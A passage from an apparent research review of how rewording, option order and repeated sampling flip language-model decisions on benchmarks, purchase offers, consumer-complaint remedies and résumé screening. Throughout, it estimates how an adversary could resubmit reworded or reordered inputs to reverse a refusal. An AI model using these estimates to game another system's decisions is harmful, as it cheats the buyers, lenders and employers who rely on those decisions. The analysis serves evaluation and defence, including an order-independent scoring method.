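| Qwen3-32B, TruthfulQA | −2.8 points | 13.7% | 25.8% |
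| Qwen3-32B, GSM8K | −1.9 points | 4.1% | 16.5% |

Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on TruthfulQA did not change, although its result on the original wording differed from the majority result for nearly a quarter of the questions. On the factual benchmarks, a result can be correct, incorrect or not attempted, so some changes are between a wrong answer and no answer. Most of Qwen3-1.7B's conflicting results on SimpleQA must be of this kind, because it had conflicting results on 47% of the questions but got only about 1% right.

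The last column is the most relevant to an adversary because it counts every question for which some wording produced a different result. This count grows with the number of paraphrases, and faulty paraphrases affect it more than they affect the other columns. If each of five paraphrases had a 5% chance of changing the meaning, 23% of the sets would contain at least one faulty paraphrase. However, a faulty paraphrase may not change the answer, and Faghih and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a stricter check.

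They also measured the share of questions that a model answered correctly in at least one wording. In some cases this share was 30 percentage points higher than the model's accuracy on the original wording. The equivalent for a seller is the share of refused offers that the buyer's model would accept in some other wording.

### Does rigid scoring create the sensitivity?

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. Many studies, including that of Sclar and colleagues, score multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the options. Others check whether the output matches a fixed pattern. Either method can mark a model wrong when it has the right answer. For example, if a template leads a model to write out an option's text instead of its letter, the probabilities of the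 bare letters may be a poor guide to what the model would have answered.

Hua and colleagues gave seven models questions from six benchmarks in 12 templates, with greedy decoding. The templates changed the instruction, the option labels and the way of requesting an answer, but not the question. The researchers scored the outputs by the usual methods and also with another model as judge. The judge was given the question, the correct answer and the response, and decided whether the response meant the same as the correct answer.

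The difference was very large for Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. When the researchers scored it by option probabilities, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. By Lior and colleagues' proposed criterion, and with a normal approximation, an evaluator would need about 2,100 templates to estimate mean accuracy using option probabilities, but one using the judge. The ranking of the four open models was also more consistent with the judge. The average correlation between rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

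Two other results count against the possibility that a lenient judge made the scores look steadier than they are. Replacing the judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, with GPT-4o-mini barely changed the scores. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a program that recognises equivalent expressions gave rankings as steady as the judge's. Hua and colleagues therefore make a convincing case that poor scoring produced many of the largest swings in accuracy. Poor scoring may also explain some of the padding losses in *Brittlebench*, which asks for a bare answer letter, because a stray quotation mark could change the form of a reply without changing the choice.

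In their human check, however, many individual answers still changed between correct and incorrect. For each benchmark, annotators graded one model's answers to 50 questions in all 12 templates. The grade varied across templates for 27% of the questions overall and for 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. The GPQA figure is uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way because it is based on only 50 questions.

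These figures are consistent with the small standard deviation. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's grade changed for 14% of the questions. If 140 of 1,000 questions behaved like independent coin tosses and the rest always got the same grade, the standard deviation of accuracy would be only 0.6 percentage points, close to the 0.5 that Hua and colleagues measured.

The human check also misses some changes, because a question counts as stable even if the model gives 12 different wrong answers to it. This probably inflates the highest figure, 88% on SimpleQA, because GPT-4.1-mini answers few of those questions correctly. In tests by Faghih and colleagues, it was correct on about 16% of the original wordings.

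Hua and colleagues take the table as evidence that templates have little effect, which is reasonable for measuring a model's accuracy. But an adversary needs only one decision to change, so the number of questions with any disagreement is much more informative for them than the standard deviation of accuracy.

The 27% figure is not an estimate of how many refusals a seller could reverse, because it includes questions that the model answered correctly in 11 of 12 templates. Those questions are like offers that the buyer would already accept. The templates also correspond to the part of the prompt that the buyer writes. Faghih and colleagues reworded the question itself, which is closer to the part the seller controls, and found conflicting results for 8 to 30% of questions with GPT-4.1, depending on the benchmark.

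### Wording compared with repeated sampling

An experiment that runs each prompt once cannot separate the effect of wording from the effect of sampling unless decoding is deterministic. Hua et al. and Faghih et al. avoided this problem by removing sampling. Romanou et al. did not remove it for every model, so they describe the share of variance they found within questions as an upper limit on the effect of surface form.

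*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) compared the variation between prompts with the variation between repeated runs of the same prompt. The researchers asked 12 models for unusual uses of a plastic bottle, running each of ten prompts 100 times on each model. They counted the ideas and used an automatic scorer to rate their originality. The choice of prompt explained 36% of the variance in originality, and repeated runs explained 11%. For the number of ideas, the prompt explained 4% and repeated runs 34%. Most of the remaining variance came from differences between models.

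The figure of 36% is probably much too high for rewording alone. Five of the ten prompts substantially change the request, such as by giving the model a creative persona or telling it to avoid generic ideas. Only four are minor variations on the basic prompt, and one of those adds a constraint on the form of the answer. The results do show that whether the prompt or sampling has the larger effect can depend on the measure, even within the same set of responses. The ratio of the two effects in a creative task is therefore a poor guide to their ratio in purchase decisions.

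The effects of wording and rounding are easier to compare at temperature zero. In the experiment by Xin and colleagues, rounding under server load changed at most 2.5% of final answers to school mathematics problems. In the tests by Faghih and colleagues on GSM8K, the result on the original wording differed from the majority result for 2.7 to 17.7% of problems, depending on the model, and 15 to 48% of problems had conflicting results. The two studies used different models and measures, so the effects can't be compared as an exact ratio. Wording still seems to matter more than rounding, particularly for a seller who can try several versions.

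### Larger models and longer reasoning

Sclar and colleagues found large spreads at every model size they tested, up to 70 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). Later studies provide mixed evidence on whether increasing model size reduces them. In the most controlled comparison, Faghih and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen3 with and without a long chain of reasoning. On GSM8K, the share of problems with conflicting results fell from 47.6% in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) to 16.5% in the largest (32 billion). On TruthfulQA, it fell unevenly from 41.1% to 25.8%. Reasoning also made results more consistent on average, but many still changed with wording.

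SimpleQA is an exception. The smallest model had conflicting results on only 8% of the questions, compared with 35% for the largest. Consistent results may only mean that a model keeps answering incorrectly, and the smallest model got none of the questions right in their original wording, which left its results little room to vary.

Romanou and colleagues conclude that frontier models are about as sensitive to surface form as smaller ones. Their table supports this for word-level changes, which reduced Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy almost as much as that of much smaller models. Reasoning helped only slightly, lowering Opus 4.5's average loss of accuracy from 2.79 to 2.38 points in a test of three word-level changes.

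The two studies differ in what they changed and what they counted, which may explain much of the conflict. Opus 4.5 lost only 0.4 points under paraphrase, the only kind of change Faghih and colleagues tested. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 are both older models, so the exact losses may not apply to current ones.

Greater accuracy can also make a model steadier. Qwen3-32B solves 94% of the GSM8K problems in their original wording, so few of them can be close to the point where its answer changes. Larger models would then flip less because they are uncertain about fewer answers. That gives less reason to expect them to be steady on a borderline offer, where more knowledge does not settle the decision.

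### Choices with no right answer

When a question has a right answer, a model that knows it will usually give it however the question is worded, so results tend to agree across wordings. A decision such as whether to accept an offer at a fair price lacks a right answer to produce that agreement. A benchmark that grades answers as correct or incorrect also cannot show whether wording moves decisions more easily towards one option than another, which matters to a seller who wants the model to accept.

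In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters a choice between two options in moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. They mainly studied framing, which they tried to vary without changing the facts, but they also tested ordinary paraphrases as a baseline. Averaged over the four kinds of case, these paraphrases flipped 11 to 23% of decisions, depending on the model and the part of the text reworded.

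The flip rate for paraphrases serves as a baseline that helps separate persuasion from chance variation. When the researchers retold a scenario to emphasise values that favoured the option the model had not chosen, 36 to 47% of decisions flipped, about twice the rate for paraphrases. More vivid descriptions of an option flipped 9 to 17%, no more than paraphrases did. Without the baseline, the second result could have looked like evidence that vivid language persuades models.

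Sampling may account for some of the baseline flips. Hwang and colleagues determined each decision by majority vote over ten samples at temperature 0.7. If a model chooses one option 80% of the time, two such votes on identical text will disagree about 4% of the time. At 60%, they will disagree about 39% of the time. Most of Llama-3.1-8B's paraphrase flips involved a shift of less than 15 percentage points in the probability of either option, so the model was close to evenly split in those cases. Most of the flips by Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B involved larger shifts and are better evidence that wording affected the decision, although ten samples can also produce shifts of that size by chance.

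Newer models can also be inconsistent in choices of this kind. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked models which of two things to deal with first, such as a dog standing safely in shallow water or an e-book reader that has fallen in beside it. Human raters always chose the object, but the researchers do not treat that as the morally right answer. Each model answered each prompt four times, with identical wording and little or no reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol gave both answers at least once on 8% of the prompts, DeepSeek V4 Pro on 35%, and MiniMax M3 on 75%.

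The same models changed their answers less often when a sturdy object replaced the person or animal, leaving only physical damage to compare. GPT-5.6 Sol never changed its answer, DeepSeek V4 Pro changed its answer on 10% of the prompts, and MiniMax M3 on 30%. This control had only ten prompts, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that competing considerations make choices less stable. At the highest reasoning settings, the share of prompts that received both answers fell to 10% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 16% for MiniMax M3. GPT-5.6 Sol was as consistent without reasoning as it was at its highest setting.

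These differences come from repeated sampling, but Li and colleagues also tested paraphrases. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote each prompt once, and two other models checked the meaning, which left 262 pairs. Four models then answered each paraphrase four times: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.3 Flash, Kimi K3 and Jev 1.13, a system that returns a choice instead of text. Their rates of choosing the person or animal changed by −5.6 to +2.1 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically reliable.

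For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the 95% interval is −6.3 to +0.3 points, so a large average shift is unlikely. For Jev, it is −22 to +10 points, so a considerable effect is possible. Li and colleagues report these overall rates but not the number of prompts on which a model's usual choice changed, so individual choices may have changed even where the overall rate barely did.

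## Tests of the order in which options appear

Reordering a question's options doesn't change their wording, so it avoids the main doubt about paraphrase tests, which is that a rewrite may have changed the meaning. A researcher asks the question with the options in two or more orders, matches each chosen letter to its option's text, and counts a flip when the texts differ. If a model answers "(a)" both when (a) is supplier North and when (a) is supplier South, its decision has flipped even though it chose the same letter.

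The flip rate depends on how many orders the researcher tries. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, tried every rotation of the options in exam questions (ABCD, BCDA and so on) and counted a flip if any rotation changed the answer. At temperature zero, GPT-4.1 mini flipped on 20% of the questions and Llama-3.1-8B on 55%. A single shuffle would give lower figures, because each extra order is another chance for the answer to change.

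### A steady lean and unpredictable change

With two options, a model that flips its answer when the order is reversed has chosen the same position both times. Suppose the flip rate is 40%. If every flip favours the first position, the model picks the first option in 70% of its answers, and whoever sets the order can decide 40% of the cases by listing a favourite first. If half the flips favour each position, the model picks the first option in 50% of its answers. Listing a favourite first then makes it win in 20% of the cases and lose in another 20%, so there is no gain on average. Only this second pattern resembles a random draw, because nobody can tell which order will help without trying it.

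When a model leans extremely toward one answer, swapping the options can change its choice without any randomness. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) showed models two sentences and asked whether the first was more stereotypical than the second. Qwen3.5-9B said yes to almost every pair in both orders, so swapping the sentences predictably reversed its verdict about which was more stereotypical nearly every time. Averaged over the two orders, it picked the stereotypical sentence 50.3% of the time, which looks like indifference.

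Models' preferences for the first or second option vary widely in size and direction. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined 27 runs in which a model chose between two texts. The share of choices that went to the first text ranged from 11% to 92%, and in the median run the order decided the choice for 40% of the items. GPT-3.5 chose the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another run of the same comparison on the same day, so even a strong preference for one position may not hold from one run to the next.

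Flip rates can also be similar when leans differ. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), the decision model Jev compared pairs of statements from two political science studies. Reversing the order flipped 8.8% of its choices in one study and 8.5% in the other. Jev leaned slightly towards the statement shown second in the first study, but had almost no lean in the other. Repeating 493 identical requests changed 1.4% of the winners, so run-to-run variation can explain only a small share of these flips.

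Reducing a model's preference for certain positions does not necessarily stop its answers from flipping when the options are reordered. When Hanna and Feng told Llama-3.1-8B to reason before answering, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the positions of the right answer fell from 5.6 to 0.8 percentage points, but its flip rate stayed at about 53%. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (2026) reports that in models that rank recommendations, too, evening out how often each position wins need not make the underlying preferences stable.

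### More options, less certainty

Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Consider, Then Choose*, studied *System One models*, such as Jev, which answer a question in a single computation and return a probability for each option instead of text. They also used two ordinary language models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B, in this way by reading the probabilities of the option letters. The models sorted bank customers' messages by purpose and newsgroup posts by topic, with 300 questions of each kind. Each question had K options, from 2 to 20, including the right one.

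K options have K! possible orders (K × (K − 1) × ... × 1). The table gives the share of answers that changed after one shuffle.

| Options | Possible orders | Qwen3-8B, bank | Qwen3-8B, newsgroups | Gemma 4 12B, bank | Gemma 4 12B, newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4.7% | 5.3% | 2.7% | 3.7% |
| 4 | 24 | 8.7% | 5.0% | 2.7% | 6.3% |
| 8 | 40,320 | 12.7% | 9.3% | 4.0% | 8.0% |
| 12 | 479 million | 11.3% | 14.3% | 8.0% | 8.7% |
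| 20 | 2.4 × 10^18 | 17.0% | 18.7% | 7.7% | 14.3% |

To find out why the rate rises, Huang and colleagues measured the model's certainty in a way that the order of options could not affect. They showed the model one option at a time, asked whether that option was correct, and took the log probability of yes minus that of no. They converted these scores into probabilities that sum to one across the options. As the number of options rose from 2 to 20, the share of questions on which Qwen3-8B gave its top option a probability below 0.9 rose from 7% to 24%. The share on which it gave that option at least 0.999 fell from 82% to 43%.

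These order-free probabilities allow a test of whether flips cluster where the margin is small. At a noise scale of 1, the margin-and-noise model predicts that each order acts like a fresh sample from these probabilities, so two orders would disagree as often as two samples do. The last column below gives this predicted disagreement rate for comparison with Qwen3-8B's flip rates at 20 options.

| Order-free probability of the top option | Observed flip rate | Predicted flip rate |
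|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | over a third | 32% or more |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 30% | 18 to 36% |
| 0.9 to 0.999 | about 17% | 0.2 to 19% |
| 0.999 and above | 7% | at most 0.2% |

Flips cluster where certainty is low, and the prediction is reasonable for the less certain questions. At near-total certainty, however, flips are at least 35 times as common as predicted, and so many questions fall in that band that it accounts for about one flip in six. A larger noise scale doesn't correct this mismatch. With two options, doubling the scale would raise the prediction to at most 6% for the top band, but to between 38 and 44% for the 0.8 to 0.9 band, well above the observed 30%.

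One likely reason is that an option can win clearly when each option is scored on its own but only narrowly when the model sees the whole list. The model's probabilities for the listed options don't help much either. For Qwen3-8B, the average probability of the chosen option was 93% in the least certain group and 99.5% in the most certain, so a buyer who checked only that figure would miss most of the difference in risk.

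Mozo Quesada and colleagues found the same general relation in eight models that report their confidence. In 79 of 82 comparisons, average confidence was lower on items that flipped than on items that did not.

Some of the growth in flips, where reordering the options changes the choice, could come from a bias toward options near the top of the list. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) tested lists of up to 160 options and found that choices became more concentrated near the top as the lists grew. Reversing the numbering did not remove this pattern, so position mattered more than the labels.

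But Huang and colleagues also found answer changes that look much more like chance variation than a preference for certain positions. With 20 options, they kept the model's three leading candidates in place, with the same letters, and shuffled only the other 17. Those 17 had almost no chance of being right according to the order-free scores, yet shuffling them changed 15.3% of Qwen3-8B's answers, nearly as many as a full shuffle (17.8%). For Gemma 4 12B, the figures were 6.0% and 11.0%.

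### Making the answer independent of order

A common remedy is to ask the question with the options in every rotation, so that each option takes each position once, and average the results. This covers all the orders when there are two options. Three options have six orders, but rotating one order produces only three of them, so the original order still determines which three the system averages. In the tests with 20 options, shuffling the options still changed 8.0% of the averaged answers, compared with 14.4% of the unaveraged ones.

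Huang and colleagues propose a two-step method, Runoff. It first scores each option alone and keeps the fewest top-scoring options that together hold at least 99% of the probability, with a minimum of three. It then ranks these options by score, lists them in every rotation of that ranking, and averages the log probabilities. Neither step uses the original order, so a deterministic model must give the same answer whatever that order was.

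Across five sets of questions, shuffling the options changed 18.6% of the two open models' ordinary answers, 9.3% of their averaged answers and none of their answers under Runoff. Runoff also reduced the share of answers that changed from 13.2% to zero for GPT-6 Luna, and from 5.3% to 0.9% for Jev. Jev's remaining changes came from run-to-run variation.

Runoff also takes less computation than full rotation when the list is long. With 20 options and four finalists, the model reads 36 option entries (20 + 4²) instead of 400. On the bank questions, Qwen3-8B took 77 milliseconds per question instead of 308. Its main weakness is on questions that need reasoning, where the first step more often discards the right answer. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, Gemma 4 12B scored 57.0% with Runoff and 60.1% with rotation. Runoff also doesn't correct for the effects of wording, so a seller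 could still change the result by rewriting an option.

### Differences between models and the effect of reasoning

Mozo Quesada and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, with twelve models and 1,638,000 decisions. Most of the questions invited stereotypes about social groups and offered three answers, one of which was that the text didn't give enough information. The researchers swapped the first two options and left the third in place. Von, a model designed to ignore the order of options, never changed its answer after the swap. Jev changed its answer on 0.1 to 2.1% of items, depending on the category of question, gpt-oss-20B on 2.5 to 6.4%, and Qwen3.5-0.8B on 38 to 73%. Rerunning ten of the configurations with the items in a different sequence changed only 0.52% of decisions.

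The lowest of these rates may not hold for closer decisions. Jev declined to name a group on 99.5% of the ambiguous questions, so few of its choices were close. In *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026), reordering the options changed 20% of Jev's answers on one classification task, although that test used only 30 questions. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four models choose the better of two summaries, without allowing ties. Swapping the order of the summaries flipped 24% of GPT-OSS-120b's verdicts and 53% of DeepSeek-V3.1's.

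Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, flipped on 40 to 67% of items when it reasoned before answering, and on 18 to 27% when Mozo Quesada and colleagues switched reasoning off. The reduction was statistically significant in all eleven categories. The researchers conclude that the reasoning process produces the instability, but this conclusion needs some caution. They left the reasoning version out of the repeat runs because of its cost, so the 0.52% figure doesn't cover its run-to-run variation, which tends to be larger in long outputs. More than half of the reasoning version's answers also used the full 4,096-token allowance, which is unusual for a three-option question.

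The effect does not hold for all models. gpt-oss-20B, which also reasons, was among the most stable models in the same test. In Hanna and Feng's experiment, reasoning lowered GPT-4.1 mini's flip rate by about seven percentage points.

### The first proposal to arrive

When sellers reply to a buyer one after another, the order of the options also depends on when each reply arrives. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which customers' AI agents search for restaurants or building contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, and pay for one of the proposals they receive.

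A business's position in the search results had little effect on the stronger models. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among three identical businesses at nearly equal rates. The order in which proposals arrived had a much larger effect. The models accepted the first proposal 60 to 100% of the time and, in most cases, almost never accepted the third. The effect was weakest for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where it accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first proposal every time in some conditions.

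Bansal and colleagues interpret this as agents taking the first acceptable offer instead of comparing offers. An agent that pays before the second proposal arrives has a different fault from one that misjudges a complete list, and requiring it to wait could be enough to correct that fault. Taking the first offer does no harm when all the offers are equal, but it leaves the customer worse off when a better one arrives later. The models tested date from 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

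For sellers, this effect is a consistent bias rather than random variation, so a business that replies faster gains an advantage in every sale without having to try several versions of its offer.

### How many draws, and who makes them

When there are few options, an adversary has far fewer orders than wordings to try. A yes-or-no question has only two orders, so after one refusal there is one more to try. If each order had an independent 12% chance of producing an acceptance, the chance of at least one acceptance would be 23% with two orders and 54% with the six orders of accept, decline and refer. With 20 products on a page, the number of orders is practically unlimited, and the experiment with the 17 unlikely options suggests that even rearranging products with no real chance of being chosen can change which product is chosen.

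The seller rarely controls the order of the options. When a buyer asks its model to accept, decline or refer an offer, the buyer writes those options. In a shop, the seller writes the listing, but the platform decides where it appears. Huang and colleagues point out that an agent often inherits an order that nobody deliberately chose, such as the layout of a page or the order in which a program registered its tools.

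Control over where products appear can be valuable to a platform. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) gave three models pages showing eight products in two rows of four, with positions assigned at random. All three models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. They estimated that Claude Sonnet 4 would choose a product 4.5% of the time if it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often if it was in the middle of the top row. Telling the models to ignore position did not remove the effect, which also appeared when they received a plain ranked list instead of a page.

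A platform can't assume that a position bias will last, since an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash reversed its bias from the bottom row to the top. The bias also depends on how much else distinguishes the products. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026), which also put a price on the first position, found that GPT-4o chose the first of two products in 56.3% of trials overall and in about 65% when the sales message on one of them had little effect.

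Sellers can still influence their position indirectly, by replying faster or paying for a sponsored place. However, Allouah and colleagues found that the "sponsored" label made a product slightly less likely to be chosen in any given position.

A buyer who shuffles the options for each request removes the advantage of any one position on average, but may accidentally let a seller get a new decision by resubmitting an unchanged offer, because the order changes each time. Runoff avoids this by deriving the order from the options, so the same offer among the same competitors always gets the same result.

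## Decisions on complaints, hiring and credit

Models also decide who gets benefits such as refunds, job interviews and loans. In controlled audits, researchers keep the facts of a case fixed, change how the text presents them, and count how often the decision changes. Published rates range from a few percent to nearly half. Much of this variation comes from differences in the model, how borderline the cases are, and what counts as a change.

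### One complaint in 36 styles

Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, used real complaints from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's public database. Two models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, each rewrote every complaint in 36 styles, and Priest instructed them to preserve every fact. The styles combined two ages, three kinds of place, two levels of education and three levels of socioeconomic status. The main test used 1,000 complaints that Priest had set aside in advance, which produced 72,000 rewrites.

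Three systems then chose a remedy for the rewrites: no action, a non-monetary correction or a payment. GPT-4o-mini (at temperature zero) and GPT-5-mini each judged their own rewrites. Jev, the decision model that returns a probability for each option, judged both sets. Priest counted Jev as choosing payment when its probability of payment passed a threshold, set so that Jev chose payment as often as the GPT model it was compared with.

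| System | Rewrites that received payment | Chance that two versions of a complaint differ on payment | Complaints with a split result across 36 styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 3.8% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 6.3% | 22.9% |
| Jev | 8.6% or 11.4%, by design | 2.6 to 3.3% | 10.0 to 12.6% |

These disagreement rates look low partly because the systems seldom approved payment. For two randomly chosen versions of the same complaint, GPT-4o-mini approved payment for the first but not the second in 1.9% of cases, and for the second but not the first in another 1.9%. Since only 8.6% of versions won payment, a complaint that won payment in one style had a 22% chance of losing it in another (1.9 divided by 8.6), while a complaint that was refused payment had a 2.1% chance of winning it (1.9 divided by 91.4).

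The systems did respond to the facts. Priest made two versions of each of 200 complaints, one with a documented bank error and a dollar loss, and one in which the problem was the writer's own mistake or followed from terms the writer had accepted. GPT-4o-mini's payment rate differed by 91.5 percentage points between the two versions. Style changes therefore mattered mainly when the facts did not settle the decision.

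### Wording, option order and repeated runs on one scale

Jev's probabilities make it possible to compare several sources of variation directly. Priest used the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If a rewording changes the probabilities of the three remedies from 60, 30 and 10% to 55, 26 and 19%, the differences are 5, 4 and 9 points. Half their sum is 9 points, so the distance is 0.09.

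| What changed between the two scorings | Mean distance |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.021 |
| The options appeared in reverse order | 0.058 |
| The wording, with the same style | 0.091 |
| The wording and the style | 0.092 |

Rewording a complaint moved Jev's probabilities more than four times as far as scoring the same text again, and about one and a half times as far as reversing the options. Also changing the style to sound older, richer or better educated added almost nothing. Most of the effect therefore came from the rewording itself, as we would expect if the probabilities varied by chance with wording.

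Both rewording distances compare a text by GPT-4o-mini with one by GPT-5-mini, so they include any consistent difference between the two models. To measure that difference, Priest split the variance in Jev's payment probability within each complaint. Differences between the two models accounted for 47% of the variance. The particular rewrite accounted for another 39%, though this share may include style effects that appeared with only one of the models. Option order and run-to-run variation contributed 12%, and style effects that appeared with both models contributed 1.6%.

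An adversary would therefore get more variety from two rewriting models than from one model writing in many styles. Some of that 47% may be a consistent bias that an adversary could learn once and reuse. When Priest took Jev's most probable remedy, Jev paid 6.6% of the complaints when GPT-4o-mini had rewritten them and 7.9% of the same complaints when GPT-5-mini had. That 1.3-point gap is larger than any Priest found between styles in the main test.

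Run-to-run variation also affects the GPT results. Priest had GPT-4o-mini decide all 36 versions of 100 complaints again, and 2.8% of the remedies changed although the texts were identical. This figure can't be subtracted from the 3.8%, because it includes changes between no action and a non-monetary correction. It does suggest that wording didn't cause every change in payment. The repeat tests did not cover GPT-5-mini. Its 6.3% could include more of this variation because the model reasons before it answers.

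Another possible explanation is that the rewrites changed the facts. Two models that had no part in the decisions, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, compared all 36 rewrites of each of 40 complaints with the originals. Claude Opus 5.5 found a change that could affect the remedy in 3.3% of rewrites, and GPT-5.2 in 11.7%. Both caught at least 98% of the deliberate edits that Priest included as a check, but they seldom flagged the same ordinary rewrites. Only 1.8% were flagged by both, so the true share of rewrites that changed the facts is uncertain.

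Priest then removed every rewrite that either model had flagged or whose dollar amounts did not match the original. On these 40 complaints, the chance that two versions differed on payment fell only from 5.0% to 4.7% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 3.3% to 3.0% for Jev. For GPT-4o-mini, this is good evidence that altered facts were not the main cause of the differences. The estimate for Jev is too imprecise to support the same conclusion, since its 95% interval allows a reduction of almost half.

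### Most of the instability is in a few complaints

The number of split complaints helps show whether every complaint is slightly unstable or a few are very unstable. The rate at which two versions disagree does not distinguish between these cases.

Suppose that all complaints are equally unstable, and let p be the chance that a version receives the less common decision for its complaint. Two versions then differ with probability 2p(1 − p). Setting this to GPT-4o-mini's 3.8% gives a p of about 1.9%. All 36 versions agree with probability

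(1 − p)^36 + p^36,

which is about 49%. The other 51% of complaints would be split.

GPT-4o-mini split on only 14.6% of complaints, meaning that its decision differed across the 36 versions of the complaint. If instability were spread evenly across complaints, GPT-5-mini would have split on 70% of them, but it split on only 22.9%. Instability is therefore concentrated in a minority of complaints. When GPT-4o-mini split on a complaint, two versions received different decisions about 26% of the time (the 3.8% rate for all complaints divided by 14.6%). If all the split complaints were alike, about five of the 36 versions of each would have received the less common decision.

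Rewording therefore helps an adversary little on most claims but a lot on a few. If five of 36 versions of an unpaid claim would win, each new version has about a one-in-seven chance. Someone with many claims could make a few attempts on each and drop those that keep failing. Failure in all 36 styles does not prove that a claim is hopeless, because a claim with a 2% chance per version would fail 36 times in a row nearly half the time.

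The 14.6% is a share of all complaints, including those that led to payment in most styles and were refused in only a few, so it is not the success rate for refused claims. Someone with such a complaint would probably have been paid at the first attempt.

The published totals imply that if GPT-4o-mini refuses payment on a randomly chosen version of a complaint, the chance that at least one of the other 35 versions would have won is between about 7 and 14%. The lower figure assumes that no complaint won payment in every style, so that all the payments fall among the split complaints. The upper figure assumes that the split complaints received as few payments as the 3.8% disagreement rate permits. Both figures apply to a claimant willing to submit up to 35 more versions, and they include any successes due to run-to-run variation or altered facts. Nobody designed the 36 styles to win payments,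 so an adversary who searched for effective wordings might do better.

### Stable averages and unstable decisions

Most audits of this kind look for discrimination, so they compare average outcomes between groups. Priest found that complaints in older, college-educated and higher-status styles received slightly more generous remedies. The largest gap in payment rates was 0.47 percentage points, between college and high-school styles judged by GPT-4o-mini. The model made different payment decisions for the two complaints in 3.8% of pairs. Differences in opposite directions cancel out in a group gap, as they do in an approval rate, but they all add to the disagreement rate.

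Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and found no reliable group differences. The models received job applications, credit files and descriptions of emergency patients under names that suggested a race and gender. They rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

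Vohra and Ravikiran also reworded the instruction in the hiring task in two ways. The estimated effect on the gap between Black and White applicants was −0.01 for one version and −0.02 for the other, and the 95% intervals exclude effects larger than 0.08 in either direction. In an earlier comparison, the applications with Black names happened to be weaker, which made the effect look large. This apparent effect disappeared when they compared ratings of the same applications.

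This null result is compatible with a high flip rate. Suppose a model shortlists 560 of 1,000 applications with Black names and 560 of 1,000 with White names. A reworded instruction causes it to reject 50 of the shortlisted applicants in each group and shortlist 50 others instead. The racial gap is still zero and the shortlisting rate is still 56%, but 10% of the applicants get a different result. A test of the racial gap would also fail to detect a new instruction that raised every rating by half a point, because the gap would stay at zero.

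Vohra and Ravikiran don't report how often individual results changed, so their paper neither supports nor contradicts Priest's figures. They also tested a different part of the prompt. They varied the employer's instruction but did not reword the application, which is the only part an applicant controls.

They did find that listing order affected the rankings. In groups of four candidates of varying quality, the first-listed candidate gained 0.11 rank positions on average (95% interval 0.03 to 0.18), equivalent to moving up one place in about one ranking in nine. This estimate is about twice the largest demographic difference in the rankings, though the data are insufficient to tell which effect is larger.

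*From Model Multiplicity to Prompt Multiplicity* (Ganesh, 2025) uses the term *prompt multiplicity* for the pattern already seen in benchmark tests, where accuracy stays stable while individual answers change. It cites inconsistency above 50% on several benchmarks and warns that an adversary can exploit prompt multiplicity by testing very large numbers of prompts.

Averages over models can hide changes, just as averages over applicants can. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, asked nine models to choose the better of two résumés or declare a tie. When the researchers rephrased the instruction by hand, the models on average declared ties between equally qualified software engineers only slightly more often. But Gemma 3 12B's tie rate rose from 37% to 89%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell from 75% to 61%.

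### Résumés, loans and investments

The highest flip rates come from hiring. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, created 102 fictional candidates for 17 occupations and presented each one in five ways: as bullet points, with redundant summaries, as paragraphs, in polished prose, and with layout errors like those from software that extracts text from documents. An automatic check rejected versions that lost required facts or added relevant skills. Each model scored every résumé separately, and the researchers compared the scores of candidates for the same job. With the better prompt format for each model, changing the presentation altered 28.5 to 45.6% of these comparisons.

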